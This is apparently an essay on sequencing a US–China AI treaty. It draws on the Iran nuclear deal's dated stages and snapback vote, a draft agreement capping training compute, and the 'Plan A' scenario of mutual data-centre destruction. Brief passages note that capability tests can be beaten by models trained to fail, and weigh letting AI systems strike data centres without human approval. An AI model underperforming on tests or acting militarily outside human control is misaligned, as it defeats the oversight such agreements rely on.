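Guterres said at the launch of China's organisation that "Every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The principle is appealing, but a body of 190 members could hardly supervise two rivals that each want to respond to a violation within months. A more workable arrangement might let the two leading states inspect each other while a wider group approves the rules for everyone else.

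Middle powers can also apply pressure without waiting for a treaty. Aguirre wants every country to license AI companies and keep those that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. Losing the European Union's market would matter a great deal to an American company, though losing a single small country's would matter little. The risk for a middle power is that leading states could retaliate by cutting off its access to the best models, which is also the inducement they find easiest to withdraw.

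Britain has made the most specific recent proposal. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 is a sensible place to start because it includes the United States, China and several of the chip-making countries. Independent checks could become a first step towards verification if governments applied them to chips and data centres as well as finished models.

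The 22 countries and China agree with Britain that humans should stay in control of AI, and the United States has agreed to this for military decisions. But none of these talks, declarations or proposals yet sets out which states would have to act first, or whether they would disclose what they have before accepting limits.

### Why a laggard might wait

China's nuclear history is an argument for holding out. China tested a bomb a little over two years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date, stayed out of the treaty for more than two decades, and then joined as a recognized nuclear-weapon state. India first tested ten years after China and got no such status. If governments expect an AI agreement to lock in the current ranking, each state that is behind has a reason to advance as far as it can before signing.

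A laggard has less reason to wait for a better offer if the leader might gain a decisive advantage in the meantime. Suppose the leader offers it 30% of the say over advanced AI today. The laggard expects to get 40% if it waits a year and narrows the gap, but it will get nothing if the leader gains a decisive advantage during that year. Waiting is worth 40% multiplied by the chance that this does not happen, so it is better than accepting only if the chance of the leader gaining that advantage is below 25%. If the laggard expects 33% instead of 40%, that threshold falls to about 9%.

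Recent evidence does not strongly favour waiting. After three years of effort, Chinese models are close behind American ones but have not caught up. Bessent thinks the Chinese chip industry is "probably many years behind", though he has an interest in saying so. A Chinese planner who expected domestic chips to improve quickly could still reasonably prefer to wait, as could an American planner who expected the US lead to grow. If both governments expect waiting to improve their position, no inducement will be large enough to persuade them to join.

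Waiting is less attractive for most middle powers, because they are not catching up. Countries that supply the chip industry may lose bargaining power as China learns to make its own chipmaking machines.

### Why a leader might refuse to pay

Bessent believes American laboratories need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. On this view, offering China benefits for joining an agreement strengthens the country that the agreement is meant to restrain. The Shenzhen meeting gives this argument some support. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. By Bessent's account, Xi agreed to human control of military decisions anyway, so the United States got a promise without visibly giving anything in return.

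But China gave up little by making that promise. It required no inspectors, lists of sites or limits on training, and Beijing probably would not accept those on the same terms. Withholding concessions also failed to bring India into the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and China today has far more industry than India had in 1974. Sanctions might persuade a small country to join, but those on China have mostly given it more reasons to build its own chips.

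A leading state can still choose carefully what it offers. Chips, weights and training methods would remain useful to a state that accepted them and then cheated. A seat on a council, rented compute and protection for declared sites would lose much of their value if the agreement ended, which gives the state that is behind a reason to maintain it. The United States would probably find these offers easier to make. China would probably consider them inadequate unless the United States also agreed to make cuts by set dates, because China would be opening its data centres in exchange for benefits that the United States could stop providing.

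## Moving from one stage to the next

Scheduling cuts for fixed dates protects the state that is behind only if someone can establish that each stage is complete and a government that stops halfway is penalized. In 1946 the United States offered neither a date nor anyone Moscow could trust to decide when a stage was complete. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had dates, inspectors whose report triggered the main exchange of concessions, and a penalty that no great power could veto.

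### Certificates and dates in the Iran deal

In the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed to limit its uranium enrichment, mostly for 10 to 15 years, and the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union agreed to lift sanctions. Neither side wanted to go first, so the negotiators tied each exchange of concessions to a named day.

| Day | What set it off | What followed |
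|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, 18 October 2015 | 90 days had passed since the UN Security Council endorsed the deal | Iran began dismantling; Western governments signed orders to lift sanctions later |
| Implementation Day, 16 January 2016 | Inspectors certified that Iran had finished | The orders took effect and most nuclear sanctions ended |
| Transition Day, 18 October 2023 | The date, or an earlier finding that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use | UN limits on Iran's missiles ended, and more sanctions were due to go |
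| Termination Day, 18 October 2025 | The date, if UN sanctions had not returned | The Security Council would close the case |

Before Implementation Day, Iran removed about two-thirds of its 19,000 centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. By American estimates, this lengthened the time Iran would need to make the fuel for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency then reported that Iran had done the work, and the sanctions ended the same day without any government having to vote on whether Iran had done enough.

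Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran, the weaker party, took its physical steps first. But it stored most of its centrifuges under inspectors' supervision instead of scrapping them, and the other side had already signed its commitments.

The later dates worked less well. By October 2023 Iran was enriching uranium to 60%, above the deal's limit of 3.67%, but the UN missile restrictions still lapsed on schedule. The Europeans kept the sanctions they were supposed to lift that day. A fixed date with no conditions rewards a state even if it breaks the deal, but without a date, whoever judges compliance can delay the reward indefinitely. Transition Day had both a date and a condition, since good conduct could bring it forward, but the only way to postpone it was to restore all the UN sanctions.

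### A veto that worked the other way round

Baruch had wanted to remove the veto. The negotiators of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal kept it but changed what the Security Council would vote on. Any participant could notify the Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to pass a resolution *keeping* the sanctions off. If it passed nothing, the old sanctions came back. Russia could not protect Iran with a veto, because blocking the resolution would restore the sanctions. The United States, Britain or France could each restore them alone by vetoing the resolution.

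Reversing the rule would work even between two states that both have a veto. If the United States accused China, China would need a resolution to escape the penalty, and the United States could veto it. The reversed rule would no longer protect a guilty state from its accusers, but the danger is that an accusation alone would be enough to penalize an innocent one.

The procedure was also slow. Officials, ministers and advisers could take 35 days to consider a complaint before the Council's 30 days began, a total of 65 days. And the procedure protected only one side. When the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran's only recourse was to stop complying too, which it began to do a year later. In 2020 the American government tried to restore the UN sanctions under the deal it had left, and thirteen of the Council's fifteen members objected.

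### How the sanctions came back in 2025

In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. On 28 August Britain, France and Germany notified the Security Council. Their right to do so would expire on 18 October. The three countries offered a delay of up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, and resumed talks with the United States.

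On 19 September the Council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, with four members in favour, nine against and two abstaining. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to postpone the decision failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September.

The mechanism worked as intended, but Russia and China declared the result invalid, so the sanctions depended on the countries willing to apply them. Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed enrichment sites at the end of the year.

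The penalty may also have been too large to use in time. European governments started the complaint procedure in January 2020, after Iran's first violations, but waited more than five years to take it to the Council. The only UN penalty available was to restore every UN sanction, which was out of proportion to a few hundred extra kilograms of uranium. *Introducing Plan A* draws a different lesson from the deal, which it says lasted barely two years. It argues that an AI agreement should finish its important work before it collapses.

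### The institute's draft: disclose, then stop together

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, puts nearly all its restrictions into one stage. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Further training of existing models would have a separate limit of 10²³. Sixteen H100 chips, the most allowed outside a monitored site, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴.

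Each state would have 120 days to find its larger groups of chips, move them into declared sites and hand over a register of their locations and serial numbers, which it would update at least every 90 days. Companies would still own the chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. The paper also describes a slower version, in which states declare sites with more than 100,000 chips in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones after that. This would allow more time to recruit inspectors, but it would also give a government more time to hide chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that inspectors could start counting chips and putting up cameras immediately if governments let them in.

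An appendix sets out six stages, of which the agreement itself is the fourth.

| Stage | What states do | What the United States gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make joint declarations, including a promise not to strike first at vital infrastructure with AI-driven cyberattacks; publish limited data on chips | Very little |
| 2 | Exchange confidential yearly reports on powerful systems and data centres; announce large training runs in advance | Secrecy about sites and plans, but no weights or algorithms |
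| 3 | Negotiate the limits and test the methods for checking them | Some access to its data centres |
| 4 | Bring the whole agreement into force | Its lead in new models |
| 5 | Work on making superintelligence safe | Continued restraint |
| 6 | Build it, using the solutions they have found | Depends on terms not yet written |

The United States would therefore make its sacrifice in stage 4, at the same time as China. It would keep its existing models, including those trained above the new limit, and its larger stock of chips. In stage 2, before any limits took effect, China would have revealed where its data centres are. North Korea refused to reveal the locations of its weapons in this way, though China has a nuclear arsenal to deter an attack.

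Scher and colleagues call the stages hypothetical and not a recommendation, and set no dates or tests for moving from one to the next. They say more about when the limits could end. Possible conditions include a years-long record of success in alignment research (making AI systems pursue what people want) and strong controls on misuse.

### Who could block a finding

The draft's American-Chinese Executive Council acts only by consensus, and each member can veto decisions of the technical body below it. The head of that body can tighten a limit in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

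The same rule covers inspections of suspicious sites. A state would have to open a site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, but if the suspected state is China or the United States, the Council cannot decide without its consent. The draft takes these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The convention's rule is the better one to copy, although it is untested because no member requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

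Another provision comes closer to the Iranian idea. If the technical body cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off, even if nobody has proved a violation. Unfortunately, either great power could veto the order.

If a dispute cannot be resolved, the draft allows a state to turn to sanctions and then to "protective actions", which include sabotage and air strikes on data centres. Any member may take these actions alone, and the Council reviews them afterwards. A state accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself, far less time than Iran had. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, before it goes, surrender or disable its larger groups of chips. It is hard to imagine either great power doing so, particularly if it is leaving because it no longer trusts the other.

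### Plan A's dates

Plan A has dates because it is a story as well as a proposal. In *AI 2040*, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. According to *AI 2040*'s announcement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without the deal.

| Date | What happens | What the leader gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | States declare their compute and stop all new training | The secrecy of its sites and the use of its lead |
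| January 2030 | Training resumes, with nearly all research public | Its training methods, permanently |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a ceiling on AI capability at the same rate; compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 | Much of its share of the world's compute |
| Mid-2030s | They pause at AI about as able as the best humans and put it to work on alignment | Any chance to pull ahead again |
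| About 2040 | They hand some powers of government to AI they trust, such as control of nuclear weapons | Part of its sovereignty |

In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, declarations come first, then a halt in training, then long negotiations over the rules for resuming. The leader makes its irreversible concession early, because it must publish its methods before training can resume.

Only one of these steps has a clear condition. In *Plan A*, a list of questions for further research, Larsen (2026) explains that the states resume training in January 2030 because they have become confident they can prevent the theft of model weights. Otherwise, they could stay paused. But the plan requires them to agree eventually on whether theft is possible, and a government content with the pause could keep doubting that theft can be prevented.

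There is no judge for later disputes. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* compares this with the World Trade Organization, which was supposed to settle disputes by procedure rather than strength. Its author expects governments to consider what they can do about a disagreement before they start destroying each other's data centres.

### The threat to destroy compute

If the deal collapses because a state breaks it, Plan A has the United States and China each destroy their own new data centres before the other can take them. The United States builds its centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, so neither country can defend them. American chips also need a regular encrypted "continue" message from China, and Chinese chips need one from the United States. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, argues that sites further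 from the rival would be more likely to cause a war, or to survive because nobody bothered to destroy them.

Each country also keeps some chips in "cold storage", in proportion to what it had before the deal. These chips survive, so the balance of power should return roughly to where it started. One contributor to the plan estimates about a 50% chance that such a deal will break down or seriously degrade within ten years, which makes the threat a central part of the plan.

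Tom Davidson doubts that anyone would carry it out. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives his reasons and the relevant shares of compute.

| | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working compute in 2040 | 35% | 20% | 45% |
| Cold storage | 80% | 8% | 12% |

Suppose the United States cheats. Destroying the data centres would leave China racing against a rival with ten times its compute, instead of less than twice as much. China would also lose a large part of its own economy, since the plan puts chip factories and robots under the same threat. It would have to fear uncontrolled AI very much to carry out the threat.

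If China cheats, the same arithmetic means the United States would gain from destruction, because it would get its tenfold advantage back. The threat is therefore more believable when the leader makes it, and a Chinese official would surely notice this. The critique mentioned above considers the opposite case, in which China's economy depends less on chips than America's and China starts the destruction to gain from it. It also points out that radar can show whether missiles are in the air, whereas detecting a dangerous advance in AI might depend on a panel of experts who disagree.

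The speed of AI progress adds to the difficulty. Plan A warns of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times more compute would make the explosion about five times faster. A hundredfold increase in compute by 2033 would then shorten a year-long explosion to about two weeks, and another hundredfold by 2040 would shorten it to less than a day. Larsen gives a range of 3.5 to 8 for each factor of ten, which puts the 2033 figure between six days and a month. The Iran deal's 65-day procedure would be too slow for an explosion that short.

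One remedy in the article is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. Trump and Xi's promise to keep humans involved in major military operations would rule this out, and I suspect few governments would mind losing this option.

Davidson's better suggestion is to freeze the number of chips and let software improve slowly. States can add chips later if they need them, but will find it very hard to scrap chips they have already built. A real drawback is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and Davidson is unsure which route is safer overall. But a freeze would also stop the growth in compute that limits how long Gan's model agreement can last.

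Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind Plan A, has moved towards the view that the country that is ahead should go first. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because much of its progress builds on American work. His argument depends on how much China copies, and estimates of that are disputed.

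### What could trigger a stage

Counted chips are the most practical trigger, but inspectors have to compare their count with an uncertain estimate of the total. Suppose outsiders estimate that a state has a million chips, give or take 5%, and inspectors find 980,000. The state could be hiding anywhere from zero to 70,000 chips. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 70,000 H100s would pass the 10²⁴ limit in about four hours. A certificate should therefore include the number of chips that could still be missing, as well as confirmation that the declared ones are present.

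A limit on training compute would also have to fall as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what used to take 27 times as many. They would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

Capability tests can justify tightening a limit, but they are poor grounds for relaxing one, because a test shows only the minimum a model can do and the developer may have trained the model to fail. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that a project produce a positive argument for safety before each new stage of development. This at least puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, though between rivals someone still has to accept the argument.

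Governments could also set limits on *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

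This measure has two advantages for a treaty. Developers can track it during training and stop when it reaches the limit. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute limit does not capture.

But reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, can make a model much better at a task without making it better at predicting text. A developer that had reached a perplexity limit could keep improving its models this way, so the limit would not be enough on its own.

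Two rival governments would also need a test text that neither side's developers had trained on, and this would be hard to guarantee if either side chose the text.

### An example with four stages

These numbers are invented, apart from the rough size of the gap. The leader has 60 of the world's 100 units of compute, the laggard has 25, and states outside the deal have the other 15. Over four stages, the leader and the laggard switch off their chips and let inspectors seal them on their own territory. If the deal collapses, each can use its unmonitored compute at once, and half of its sealed compute works again within six months.

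In the leader-last order, the laggard seals its entire stock in the first two stages, and the leader seals its own in the last two. The leader-first order reverses this. In the matched order, each side seals a quarter of its original stock at every stage. The table shows each side's unmonitored compute, with the leader's figure first. This is also the compute each side has on the day of a collapse.

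| End of stage | Leader last | Leader first | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 / 25 | 60 / 25 | 60 / 25 |
| 1 | 60 / 12.5 | 30 / 25 | 45 / 18.8 |
| 2 | 60 / 0 | 0 / 25 | 30 / 12.5 |
| 3 | 30 / 0 | 0 / 12.5 | 15 / 6.3 |
| 4 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Six months after a collapse, the positions are less extreme.

| Collapse after stage | Leader last | Leader first | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|
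| 1 | 60 / 18.8 | 45 / 25 | 52.5 / 21.9 |
| 2 | 60 / 12.5 | 30 / 25 | 45 / 18.8 |
| 3 | 45 / 12.5 | 30 / 18.8 | 37.5 / 15.6 |
| 4 | 30 / 12.5 | 30 / 12.5 | 30 / 12.5 |

The leader starts with 2.4 times the laggard's compute. In the leader-last order, this rises to 4.8 times after stage 2, when the leader's turn comes. If certifying the stage requires the leader's consent, it has a strong incentive to find fault. In the leader-first order, the laggard has the same incentive because it has 25 working units and the leader has none. The leader is still slightly ahead six months later, but its weakness before then could threaten its survival.

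The matched order keeps the ratio at 2.4 throughout. One side must still seal first within each stage, and in the first three stages it can be the leader, which would stay ahead even if the laggard then refused. After sealing its quarter, the leader would have 45 units against 25 in stage 1, 30 against 18.8 in stage 2, and 15 against 12.5 in stage 3. In stage 4 it would have nothing against the laggard's 6.3.

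Because chips could be hidden, inspectors should meet a stricter test before each stage begins. They should be able to rule out a hidden stock as large as the leader's remaining margin in unmonitored compute at the end of that stage. This margin is 26 units after stage 1, 17.5 after stage 2, 8.8 after stage 3 and zero after stage 4. Koopmanschap and Barten expected about 5% of the world's AI chips to stay untraced. Even if the laggard held all of them, the leader would still be ahead after stage 3, with 15 units to the laggard's 11.3. After stage 4, the leader would have nothing running, while the laggard would have 5 units.

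The laggard would want the same assurance. If the leader had hidden 5 units, it would have 20 units after stage 3 to the laggard's 6.3, more than three times as much, and the laggard would have fallen further behind after sealing three-quarters of its chips. Both states would have reason to stop at stage 3 until inspectors could search much better. The agreement should specify in advance how much better the searches must be and the date by which the states will reconsider moving on.
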